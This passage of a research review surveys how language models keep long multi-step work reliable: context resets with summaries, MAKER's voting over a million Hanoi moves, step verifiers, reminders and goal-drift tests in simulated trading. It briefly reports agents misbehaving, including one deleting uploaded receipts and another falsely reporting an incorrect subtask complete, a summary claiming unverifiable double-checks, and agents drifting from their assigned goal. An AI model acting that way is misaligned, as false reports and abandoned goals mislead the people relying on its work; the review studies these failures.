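| A record written by a fixed rule and the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

The rule-written record lists the finished problems, the latest answers that fit, and the problem in progress. The solver's performance with this record shows roughly how well it can do when given an exact account of its progress.

Dropping old text and copying the last 256 tokens raised accuracy by 27.1 percentage points. Replacing half of the copied text with a trained summary added 8.2 points, and using the rule-written record instead added 13.5. Dropping old text therefore accounted for about two thirds of the total improvement with the record, even though the copied tokens were a crude state to carry forward. An untrained summary was no better than copying, although the 4-billion-parameter summarizer was larger than the solver.

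In the single long context, accuracy fell below 5% on the last problems, which were unrelated to the earlier ones. The researchers attribute the fall to length, but by then the context also contained many of the model's own wrong answers, so self-conditioning may have contributed. Repeating the test with every earlier answer corrected, as Sinha and colleagues did in their experiment, would separate the two effects.

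The trained summaries helped mainly by recording which problems the solver had finished. They did this in 90.0% of cases, against 51.8% for the untrained ones. In one example, the cut fell in the middle of problem 13, a multiplication. The untrained summary contained only that multiplication, so the solver finished it, gave the result as its final answer and never attempted the other 51 problems. The trained summary also recorded that problems 1 to 12 were done, and the solver got 63 of the 64 right.

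That summary also included the claim that the model had verified all its answers by two methods "where possible". This claim could not be checked at the next stage.

The experiment is unusually favourable to context resets because no multiplication needs the result of another. The state has to contain little more than a position in a list, and the researchers trained the summarizer on this same task. In a problem whose steps depend on each other, dropping text could do more harm and the content of the state could matter more.

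A correct record may still fail if the next stage becomes too long. Researchers tested this with Reasoning Cache, in which each stage is a complete attempt of up to 16K tokens and the next attempt starts from a written record. They replaced the model's record with a list of its latest answers generated by rules, and allowed eight attempts. On problems 57 to 63, accuracy reached 28%, compared with 80% for the trained summaries in one run.

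In the printed run, the solver ignored its progress and started again at problem 1. After about 8,800 tokens, it was using numbers from other problems. The list showed what the solver had already answered, but the solver's context grew long again before it reached the problems it kept getting wrong.

### Results on mathematics and puzzles

For harder tests, the researchers used two solvers, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The tests were 220 competition mathematics problems and three kinds of puzzle: Sokoban; Zebra, where clues determine who lives in which house; and Futoshiki, a number grid with inequality signs between cells. Each solver could write up to 32K tokens per problem, and both Delethink and Reasoning Cache ran without their own training.

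| Task and solver | Single long context | Untrained summaries | Reasoning Cache | Delethink | Trained summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 16.1% | 17.8% | 17.9% | 17.3% | 19.0% |
| Mathematics, 4 billion | 40.4% | 45.0% | 45.9% | 44.6% | 46.5% |
| Zebra, 4 billion | 48.1% | 51.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 54.6% |
| Sokoban, 4 billion | 37.5% | 34.0% | 39.9% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
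| Futoshiki, 4 billion | 45.2% | 34.2% | 42.4% | 45.9% | 46.1% |

On mathematics, untrained summaries produced most of the improvement over a single context, and training the summarizer added only 1.3 and 1.5 points. On Sokoban and Futoshiki, untrained summaries did worse than a single context and trained summaries did better. The gain on Futoshiki was only 0.9 points, which is no larger than its standard error.

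The printed examples show what a summary needed to include for the puzzles. On one Sokoban puzzle, the summary written without training went back over recent moves until it reached its length limit and never described the board. The summary written after training gave the coordinate system, the positions of the boxes and goals, the plan and the current step. With that summary, the solver finished the puzzle after about 19,000 tokens, while the other run used all 65,536 tokens allowed and gave a wrong answer. The researchers chose their examples from problems where training clearly helped.

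Untrained summaries also introduced new errors. A program compared the numbers and other facts in each summary with the reasoning it came from. For the 4-billion-parameter solver on mathematics, 29.5% of the facts in the untrained summaries were missing from the reasoning or conflicted with it. Training reduced this to 6.8%, but the share of facts from the reasoning that the summaries kept rose only from 22% to 27%.

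One geometry problem shows how such an error spreads. The solver needed the centre of the circle through the corners of each of four triangles, and had found three when the stage ended. The untrained summary gave the fourth triangle the same centre as the third, and the solver used that invented result and got the wrong area. The trained summary listed the fourth centre as unfinished, and the solver completed it and got the right area. A useful summary therefore has to include each result and whether it is settled or still open.

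Training a summarizer only to stay within its length limit produced summaries with a median of 139 tokens, but lowered accuracy on three years of the AIME from 55.3% without training to 48.1%. Training it with the full reward raised accuracy to 59.3%.

The gain over a single long context grew when the limit rose to 128K tokens, although the summarizers were trained only on the first 4K tokens of each chain.

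| Task and solver | Gain of trained summaries over a single context at 128K |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 4.0 points |
| Mathematics, 4 billion | 8.0 points |
| Zebra, 4 billion | 17.2 points |
| Sokoban, 4 billion | 5.5 points |
| Futoshiki, 4 billion | 2.6 points |

These figures count a run without an answer as wrong. When the researchers forced every unfinished run to answer, the gain on Zebra fell to 11.0 points and the other gains changed by less than two. The single-context model often stopped early or got stuck repeating itself, and on the puzzles it often wrote that it was giving up. As with Delethink, part of the benefit may come from keeping the model working longer.

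More reasoning could also make up for a weaker summary. For the 4-billion-parameter solver on mathematics, the advantage of trained over untrained summaries shrank from 1.6 points at 32K to zero at 128K. The researchers suggest that the solver had time to rederive what the weaker summaries had left out.

At 128K, Reasoning Cache overtook TruSuCo by 4.2 points on mathematics with the larger solver and by 2.6 points on Zebra. It makes new attempts even after the solver has answered, which usually helped. On Futoshiki this sometimes hurt, because a wrong conclusion that the puzzle had no solution entered the record and later attempts repeated it.

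Both solvers are small, and the researchers chose them because their reasoning deteriorates early in a long context. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, larger models handled long contexts much better, so they may gain less from dropping text. They might also write adequate summaries without special training.

### Keeping the chain and repeating its findings

In InsightReplay, Lei and colleagues' method, the model periodically lists its main findings, then continues with both the list and all its earlier reasoning in context. This avoids the risk of discarding something useful. A later list can correct an earlier one, and the working remains available for checking. However, the context keeps growing, and old mistakes stay in it.

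The researchers first tested how much of a reasoning chain's value its findings preserve. They had Qwen3-8B solve 60 AIME problems and extract five to seven findings from each chain. Then they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer when it had to answer immediately.

| Text in the model's reasoning | Average length in tokens | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
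| Full chain | 16,731 | 0.512 |
| Findings only | 236 | 0.387 |
| Full chain, then findings | 16,967 | 0.545 |
| Random text, then findings | 16,967 | 0.127 |

The findings alone kept about three quarters of the probability with 1.4% of the tokens, but they did not fully replace the chain. The test probably overstates how well the findings would work as a summary passed between stages, because the model extracted them from finished chains and some lists may have included the answer. A summary written partway through a problem has to support reasoning that hasn't happened yet.

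Lei and colleagues argue that repetition helps because a model's attention to a finding fades with distance. To test this, they inserted blank filler that lengthened the gap between the finding and the answer by 40%. The attention score fell by 19.2% in Qwen3-8B and by 3.3% in Gemma-4-31B. These are raw scores. The model converts them into shares of attention based on the differences between them, so a 19.2% lower score does not mean 19.2% less attention.

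The main experiment tested six models with about 4 to 35 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming problems, for a total of 24 combinations of model and test. Three rounds of listing and continuing raised accuracy in all 24, by an average of 1.65 percentage points. The largest gain, from 25.8% to 35.0%, came from one model on 62 programming problems. Without that case, the average gain is about 1.3 points.

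Some of this gain came from thinking for longer. As a control, the researchers told the models to continue and double-check without listing any findings, which raised accuracy by 0.61 points.

| Method | Tokens compared with an ordinary chain | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Continue without listing findings | 1.12 times | 0.61 points |
| One round of findings | 1.14 times | 0.90 points |
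| Three rounds of findings | 1.36 times | 1.65 points |

Lei and colleagues attribute the 1.04-point advantage of three rounds over the control to the repeated findings. But three rounds also used about a fifth more tokens than the control. One round used almost the same number of tokens as the control and gained only 0.29 points more. A control with three rounds of double-checking would show how much of the 1.04-point advantage comes from the findings.

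The researchers also used the method to train a 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. With ordinary chains, the model's average accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose to 27.9% and then fell to 21.6%. With repeated findings, accuracy peaked at 28.8% and stayed between 25% and 29%. The researchers report one run of each kind, so the difference in stability could be due to chance.

Neither research team compared InsightReplay with TruSuCo. A fair test would run both with the same solver and the same total computation, on problems where earlier text is sometimes useful and sometimes misleading.

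## How can each step be checked before the next begins?

A summary can pass a wrong result to the next stage as easily as a right one, so a staged design also needs a way to catch errors between stages. It can repeat each step in several fresh calls and compare the answers, test the result with a program, score it with a trained verifier, or have the model review its own work. With repetition, a small model made more than a million moves of a puzzle without an error. Repetition fails when most of the calls make the same mistake, and each of the other checks also misses some errors.

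The million-move system is MAKER, from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025). They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which had become the subject of a dispute about reasoning models a few months earlier.

### Towers of Hanoi and the reasoning-collapse dispute

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time from the top of a stack and never placing a disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,048,575 for twenty.

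*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses on larger versions of this and three other puzzles. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Claude was almost perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight and soon solved none. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful difference.

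Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment. At about ten tokens per move, the full list of moves for 13 disks does not fit in 64,000 tokens, and some models wrote that they were stopping early to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. He also pointed out that in another puzzle, River Crossing, the models had scored zero for failing to solve some problems that had no solution.

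Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks but kept their main conclusion. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, only a few hundred tokens into the answer, which is too early for a length limit to explain.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), a replication, also found failures that output length did not explain. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, and it still failed at around eight disks. But it solved River Crossing problems with 100 pairs of travellers once the researchers used only solvable ones.

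The Hanoi results on the two sides are compatible, because a model can know the method well enough to write it as a program and still be unable to carry out hundreds of moves reliably. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this reading. Models received an explicit rule for ten disks, and their accuracy fell with the number of moves roughly as it would if small random errors were adding up. The models in the original dispute are now old. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds on block-stacking problems similar to another of the Apple puzzles.

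### One move per call

MAKER treats execution as an error-correction problem. It uses a separate model call for each move, so no call's context includes the reasoning behind earlier moves.

1. The software sends the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position.
2. The model returns the next move and the position that results.
3. The software discards the answer if it is too long or in the wrong format.
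4. It repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.
5. The winning position becomes the starting point for the next move.

The strategy has two rules. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the next move shifts that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the next move is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is. Each call therefore has one correct answer, so the software can count votes by looking for identical answers.

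To see how voting helps, suppose each call gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. Whenever the right answer wins, it has exactly *k* more votes than the wrong one. Swapping the right and wrong votes turns this into a race that the wrong answer wins, and makes it less likely by a factor of (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))<sup>k</sup>. The odds of choosing the right answer are therefore (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))<sup>k</sup> to 1. Over *s* steps,

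success = (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)<sup>k</sup>)<sup>−s</sup>

If a model answered each step correctly 99.8% of the time, a right answer would be 499 times as likely as a wrong one. Each additional vote in an answer's lead would multiply the odds that it is right by 499 again.

| Lead required | Chance of accepting a wrong answer at one step | Errors expected in 1,048,575 steps | Chance of no error at all |
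|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 1 in 500 | 2,097 | practically zero |
| *k* = 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 4.2 | 1.5% |
| *k* = 3 | 1 in 124 million | 0.008 | 99.2% |

With *k* = 1 there is no real vote, because the first answer wins, and the formula reduces to the ordinary compounding of errors.

### Why the cost stays manageable

When accuracy *p* is high, a step needs about *k* ÷ (2*p* − 1) votes. For *k* = 3 and 99.8% accuracy, that comes to 3.01 votes per step, or about 3.2 million calls for the whole puzzle, not counting discarded answers.

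A longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. If the task were a thousand times longer, with about a billion steps, a lead of three would leave about eight errors. A lead of four would give a 98% chance of none and raise the cost per step by only a third. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*.

The cost rises much faster if each call has to write several steps. A call that writes *m* steps is right only if all of them are right, which has probability *p*<sup>m</sup>. Wrong answers can go wrong in many different places, so they rarely match. For a given lead, and with *c* as the cost of generating one step,

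total cost ≈ *c* × *s* × *k* ÷ (*p*<sup>m−1</sup> × (2*p* − 1))

At 99.8% per-step accuracy, 100-step calls cost 22% more than single-step calls, 1,000-step calls cost 7.4 times as much, and 10,000-step calls cost about 490 million times as much.

The growth is exponential, but it starts slowly. Calls of ten steps would take only 2% more computation by this formula, and they would save some by sending the rules and strategy less often. The calculation rules out very long calls, but it doesn't show that one step is better than ten. It also assumes accuracy per step stays the same in longer calls, but the experiments on long contexts suggest it often falls.

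### The million-step run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on a random sample of steps. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not write a long chain of thought before answering, had the lowest expected cost of the commercial models. Its errors seemed to be independent, since in two runs on the same 10,000 steps it got no step wrong both times.

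The full run used gpt-4.1-mini with a limit of 750 tokens per answer, and an answer had to lead by three votes to be accepted. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps needed only three votes, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially with each further round.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The smallest disk had just moved, so the only correct move was to take disk 2 from the third peg to the second. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the wrong answers that the researchers print, the model mistook disk 14, the first on the third peg's list, for the top disk, which was disk 2. It therefore moved disk 13 onto that peg, which the rules forbid. These answers also recorded the new position in two different ways. Only identical answers counted together, so the wrong votes were split and the right answer could pull ahead more easily.

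About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with around one in a thousand shorter answers. In one long answer to a puzzle, the model wrongly decided that it could move a disk from underneath another. It then found three legal moves where the strategy allowed only one, and kept contradicting itself until it ran out of tokens. Discarding suspicious answers helped to prevent more steps like this one.

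Long answers were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they and badly formatted answers tended to cluster on the same steps. When these answers were counted, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would produce. Discarding these answers removed some of the excess.

### What the puzzle made easy

The researchers gave MAKER both the strategy and the division into steps. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), published by Cognizant, the company whose laboratory led the work, acknowledges that MAKER carries out a known plan and that the method has yet to be applied to planning and new ideas.

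The supplied plan also has to be right, because voting checks only whether the calls follow it. The clockwise rule moves the stack to the third peg only when the number of disks is even. With 19 disks, every call could follow the rule and every vote could be unanimous, but the stack would end up on the second peg.

The resets were safe because the state carried between calls, three short lists and the previous move, contained everything the model needed for the next move. A half-written proof or a large program has no such complete description, so a single-step call might lack a fact it needs.

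Voting also needs answers that the software can compare, and two explanations of the same idea rarely have identical wording. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that judgement could also be wrong.

In an early test, gpt-4.1-mini had to break multiplication problems into smaller ones itself and vote on both the breakdowns and the results. It solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is only a modest step towards open-ended work, because multiplication has exact answers and divides neatly into smaller multiplications.

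### When most calls make the same mistake

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. Suppose that at one step the model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. If an answer must lead by three votes to win, the right one wins only 23% of the time. Raising the required lead to ten lowers this to 1.7%, because extra votes favor the more common answer, which here is wrong. One such step in a million-step task would ruin most runs, even if the average accuracy looked excellent.

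*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles. A row holds *n* red checkers, an empty cell and *n* blue checkers. The two colours have to swap sides by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one checker of the other colour. The puzzle takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, so even 12 checkers of each colour need only 168. As in MAKER, the researchers supplied the strategy.

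OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most steps, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few steps once there were 12 checkers of each colour. The hard steps differed between models, so votes from a mixture of models might help.

LEAD accepts the single-step answers if they are unanimous. If they disagree, the model looks further ahead, writing eight steps at a time from both the current position and the one before it. The system discards any attempt that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote on the next move.

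| Method with o4-mini | Success, 11 checkers of each colour | Success, 12 of each colour | Tokens per attempt, 12 of each colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per step | 14% | 0% | 0.4 million |
| One call per step, with voting | 76% | 16% | 1.3 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 5.6 million |

LEAD succeeded 56% of the time with 12 checkers of each colour and 76% of the time with 13, so a longer puzzle is not always harder for it. Starting from the previous position was the most important part of the method. Without it, success with 12 of each colour fell to 4%.

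GPT-5.2 got one step right only half the time when it started at that step, but every time when it started two steps earlier and reached that step in the same answer. A short stretch of correct work can therefore help a model, even though a history of errors can harm it. This complicates the case for giving each call as little history as possible.

Unanimous answers can also be wrong. For GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers of each colour, 17 single-step calls agreed on a wrong answer so often that LEAD would have failed almost every time. Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of votes to 70, which made unanimous wrong answers less likely and sent more steps to the eight-step procedure. The cost rose to about 21 times that of ordinary voting.

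A program that counts the checkers might have caught many of these errors with much less computation. On its hardest steps, o4-mini usually dropped a red checker from a long row of them, and GPT-5.2 usually added a blue one. The program would reject both boards, leaving the correct answers to win the vote. MAKER's format check similarly discarded any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Pushkin and Abbé did not test a count, but they suggest numbering the checkers so the model can track them more easily.

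### Less regular tasks

Tasks on a computer or phone rarely have a single correct next step, so voting on identical answers is difficult. Experiments on these tasks have tested other ways of splitting and checking the work.

*OS-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on long, repetitive computer tasks and found that dividing the work through a coordinating model made results worse. In one run, the agents completed four subtasks correctly. On the fifth, an agent decided that the receipts it had uploaded were wrong and removed them, then looked for them in the wrong folder and reported failure. The system could have restored the receipts before the next stage, but the coordinator started the next agent anyway. That agent misread its instructions, finished the task incorrectly, and reported its subtask as complete.

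*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) tested a system that used separate agents to plan, decide and act on phone tasks. Removing this division lowered success on one set of tasks by 26.1 percentage points, but the division brought no significant gain on short tasks that used a single screen. The system also read back typed text to check that the phone had received it correctly. Removing this check changed success by only 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance. A check helps only when the error it looks for occurs, and typing errors may have been rare or easy to notice in other ways.

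### Trained step verifiers

For written reasoning with no simulator or fixed format, a second model can score each step. This model, called a process reward model, reads the question and the reasoning so far and estimates whether the latest step is sound. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) made the approach widely known, using human labels on the individual steps of mathematics solutions.

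Researchers now often compare verifiers on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics problems with written solutions. The verifier has to find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. As *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, the score balances missed errors against false alarms. It is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on faulty solutions × accuracy on correct solutions) ÷ (accuracy on faulty solutions + accuracy on correct solutions)

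A verifier that approves everything gets every correct solution right but no faulty ones, so its F1 score is 0%. One that gets 90% of the correct solutions and 50% of the faulty ones right scores 64%.

How well a verifier judges steps depends heavily on how researchers label its training data. Human labels are expensive, so many researchers have a model complete the solution several times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a verifier trained this way had an average F1 score of 27.7, while one trained to reward steps that raise the chance of success scored 36.6.

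| Training signal | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often completions from the step succeed | 35.2 | 38.8 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| How much the step raises the chance of success | 51.8 | 43.8 | 27.6 | 23.1 |

Both verifiers were weakest on the two sets of olympiad-level problems, where a model is most likely to need help.

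Labels based on completions can mark a wrong step as good, because a strong reasoning model often recovers from the error and still reaches the right answer. This problem may grow as models improve. Labelling steps directly avoids it. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the strongest verifier overall was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which benefited from large-scale labelling of individual steps. A verifier trained on automatically generated labels scored very low.

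Even a useful verifier reduces errors much less than successful voting. If a verifier catches half the errors of a model with 99.8% per-step accuracy, and a retry always corrects the errors it catches, the model's horizon length at 50% success doubles from 346 steps to about 693. Voting with a lead of two would extend it to about 173,000 steps if the errors were independent. But voting needs answers that the software can match, whereas a verifier can score a line of an argument even if no other call has worded it the same way.

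Verifiers can also help choose between finished attempts. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested this with agents that use tools. The best method kept the attempts that a judge expected to succeed, then chose among them by the quality of their steps. It improved results for every model that generated attempts. A misjudged step matters less here than in a check before each step, because it need not decide the outcome.

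### Programs and formal solvers

A program that checks steps gives the same result every time and does not repeat the model's misreadings. The simulator used by Shojaee and colleagues checks that each Tower of Hanoi move takes the top disk from a peg and does not place it on a smaller one. Such a check would have immediately rejected the wrong answers at MAKER's step 10,241.

However, a rule checker tests only whether a move is legal, not whether it is useful. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns at the Hanoi puzzle, each proposing a few moves. The pair did worse than a single copy and began to struggle at four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves, but they moved disks back and forth without ever finishing.

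Voting and a rule checker therefore catch different errors.

| Fault in a Hanoi run | Voting | Program that knows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| One call makes a random illegal move | Usually rejects it | Rejects it |
| Most calls make the same illegal move | Usually accepts it | Rejects it |
| One call makes a legal move in the wrong direction | Usually rejects it | Accepts it |
| The supplied strategy leads to the wrong peg | Accepts every move | Accepts every move |

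A formal solver can run this kind of check on any problem that can be expressed as logical conditions. It can confirm that an answer meets the conditions it receives, but it cannot check whether those conditions match what the user wrote. In Kawada's experiments, errors in extracting the conditions sometimes caused a mismatch, and models often failed to repair an answer even after the solver had found a conflict.

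A program can also take over a step entirely. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on problems built from circuits of different depths. Without tools, the models collapsed on the deep circuits, but their accuracy per step was much more stable when they could write and run code. Where exact code is possible, step-by-step checking may be unnecessary. Lawsen's short Hanoi programs are a simple example. Meyerson and colleagues accept that code would solve their puzzle, but they chose the puzzle to study how reliably models carry out long sequences. With code, the risk is in the program itself, which can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem.

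### Asking the model to check itself

Self-checking needs no second model or formal rules, but it is weakest at finding errors. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a language model acting as judge was much better at recognising correct solutions than at finding the error in faulty ones, and its error detection got worse on harder problems. Training a verifier on the model's own judgements, without human labels, raised the F1 score by 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench, and raised accuracy on faulty Omni-MATH solutions by 15 points. The model's judgements therefore contained more information about errors than its direct verdicts showed.

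The judge in that test reviewed finished solutions. A model reviewing its own work during a long chain may also be committed to a mistake already. On the hardest puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues found that models often fixed on an early wrong solution and spent the rest of their tokens on it. On easy puzzles, they often found the right solution early but went on to explore wrong ones. More checking therefore doesn't always bring a model closer to the right answer.

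Models find errors more reliably in some tasks than in others. Repeated checks can also fill the context, as they did in the running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues.

Having a fresh call redo the step avoids some of these problems. The new call does not see the earlier answer, so that answer cannot influence it, and the check adds nothing to the main context. But the new call uses the same model, so it can make the same mistakes. At MAKER's step 10,241, fresh calls repeatedly misread the same list of disks, and a review by that model could easily have misread it too.

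## Does restating the task or the state keep a model on course?

A reminder works best when it gives the model the correct value of something it would otherwise get wrong in later steps. Repeating the task or goal is less reliable, because a model can read it correctly and still build on an earlier mistake. In the experiments where reminders worked best, however, they came from software that already had the correct value.

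A reminder can restate an instruction, a goal or the current state. For an agent that trades shares, "invest the whole budget" is an instruction, "maximise profit" is the goal, and "40% of the portfolio is in low-emission stocks" is the state. Software can store the instruction and the goal once and repeat them exactly, but the state changes as the agent works, so someone or something has to keep track of it.

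### A counter in a 400-step ledger

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested reminders on a task in which every step is easy. The model reads the rules once and then receives 400 records, one per message. Each record has a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random token. The model answers with a running count of the records, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the token. If the code has appeared before, it instead writes the count and the French word for a duplicate. All the model's answers, including the wrong ones, stay in its context.

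The reminder experiments used Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. Serval separately scored the counter, the handling of the current record and the recognition of duplicates. Without any added text, the counter was never wrong in 16,000 steps, which covered 20 runs on each of two machines. Duplicate recognition got worse, and on the first machine the chance of a first error rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. Some late errors involved codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and in others the model reported new codes as old ones.

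Serval then put extra text before each message, but this text did not stay in the history. The results on the second machine were as follows.

| Text before each message | Runs with a counter error | Duplicate recognition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | Errors mostly late in the run |
| Irrelevant prose and invented codes | 20 of 20 | No clear change |
| A list of the codes already seen | 20 of 20 | About 77% fewer errors |
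| The rules, word for word | 6 of 8 | An error within 25 steps in every run |

The irrelevant text also broke the counter in all 20 runs on the first machine. Its effect on how the current record was handled was too small to distinguish from chance. The list of codes improved duplicate recognition, the part of the task it described, but damaged the counter, so a test of duplicate recognition alone would have missed the damage.

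Repeating the rules damaged the counter less than the irrelevant text did, but early duplicate errors followed in all 12 runs (eight on one machine and four on the other). Serval reports this as an observation rather than a tested effect because there were so few runs. The cause is unknown. In a separate test, a list of codes that never occurred in the ledger broke the counter about as early and as often as the real list did, so the layout of the added text may matter more than its meaning.

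Two further experiments tested a reminder of the state. In the first, at about step 100, Serval set the counter in the model's latest answer to 10 above the true count and let the run continue to step 200. If the true count was 101, the history now showed 111, and the model went on to 112. All 20 runs kept the error. Serval repeated the runs with an exact reminder, "last valid counter = N", before each later message, and all 20 returned to the true count within two steps.

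The model could have recounted the records, which were all still in its context. But its task was to keep a running count, and the obvious way to do that is to add one to the previous value. The experiment therefore shows that the model relied on its earlier answer, but doesn't show why.

The second experiment put the irrelevant text before every message for 200 steps and added different reminders to it.

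| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong counter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| The exact count, once, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |
| The exact count before every message | 0 of 20 | 0% |

The reminder added about 17 tokens to a prompt of roughly 6,700. A single reminder was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, four recovered and stayed correct, four recovered and later failed again, five never recovered, and one recovered only briefly. The last run made its first error too near the end to judge. Serval did not test any frequency between once and every message, so it is unknown whether a reminder every ten steps would be enough.

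These results come from one artificial task in French, and a thinking model might behave differently. The counter only rises by one each time, whereas the running totals that Sinha and colleagues tested went wrong even without added text. No failures in 20 runs is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to 17%. The reminder came from an oracle, a source that is right by construction, which here was software that only had to count the messages it had sent. If software can count the records, no model is needed to do it, and few states in real work are so easy to compute.

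### Recaps in conversation

Restating the task helps more clearly when the user has given it in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into short parts and had a simulated user reveal at most one part per turn. In one example, the user first says only that Jay is getting ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

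Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the model received the instruction in parts, over several messages, than when it received the whole instruction at once. When the researchers put all the parts in one message, as a list, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had not made it unclear.

The researchers then tested two kinds of recap with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on programming, database, mathematics and tool-use tasks. A final recap repeats all the parts in an extra message at the end. A running recap repeats all earlier parts each time the user adds a new one.

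| How the model receives the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, all at once | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All parts in one list | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One part per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One part per turn, with a running recap | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One part per turn, then a final recap | 66.5% | 76.6% |

The final recap gives the model the same parts as the single list, yet the model scores 14 to 18 points lower with the recap. The main difference is the conversation before the recap. The split conversations even had an advantage, because they ended in success as soon as the model gave a correct answer.

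Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those answers when the missing details arrive. A recap restores what the user said but leaves the model's wrong attempts in the context. DRIFT-Bench also suggests that restating information isn't enough, since putting a full list of conditions in the prompt hardly changed accuracy.

The final recap is also hard to use in practice, because a system does not know which message will be the user's last. The system could instead start a new context with all the parts in one message. The single-list scores suggest that this would recover most of the loss if the model needs nothing else from the conversation. The researchers tested recaps on only two models, both now old. Two early reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others when given the task in parts.

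### Reminding an agent of its goal

A goal can stay in the context throughout a run and still lose its influence. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage portfolios in a simulated stock market. The system prompt, at the start of the context, set a goal such as maximising profit. The agents then received news articles and emails containing arguments for a competing goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, but no instruction to adopt it.

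The researchers measured the share of the available budget that an agent invested in stocks that suited its goal, then compared it with the share in a run without pressure. A share of 60%, compared with 80% without pressure, would give a drift score of 0.2. After 30 trading quarters with a plain statement of the goal, four models scored from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions.

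A stronger prompt significantly reduced drift in every model. It told the agent that profit was its "one and only goal", and to spend its whole quarterly budget on this goal and ignore emissions. Some of the improvement may have come from the spending rule, since unspent money could also count as drift. The test supports stating the goal clearly at the start, but it did not vary how often the agent read the goal.

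Newer models resisted the same kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B with a strong prompt and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had each model take over a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, with the original goal still in the system prompt.

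Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept moving away from the goal. With thinking enabled, Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

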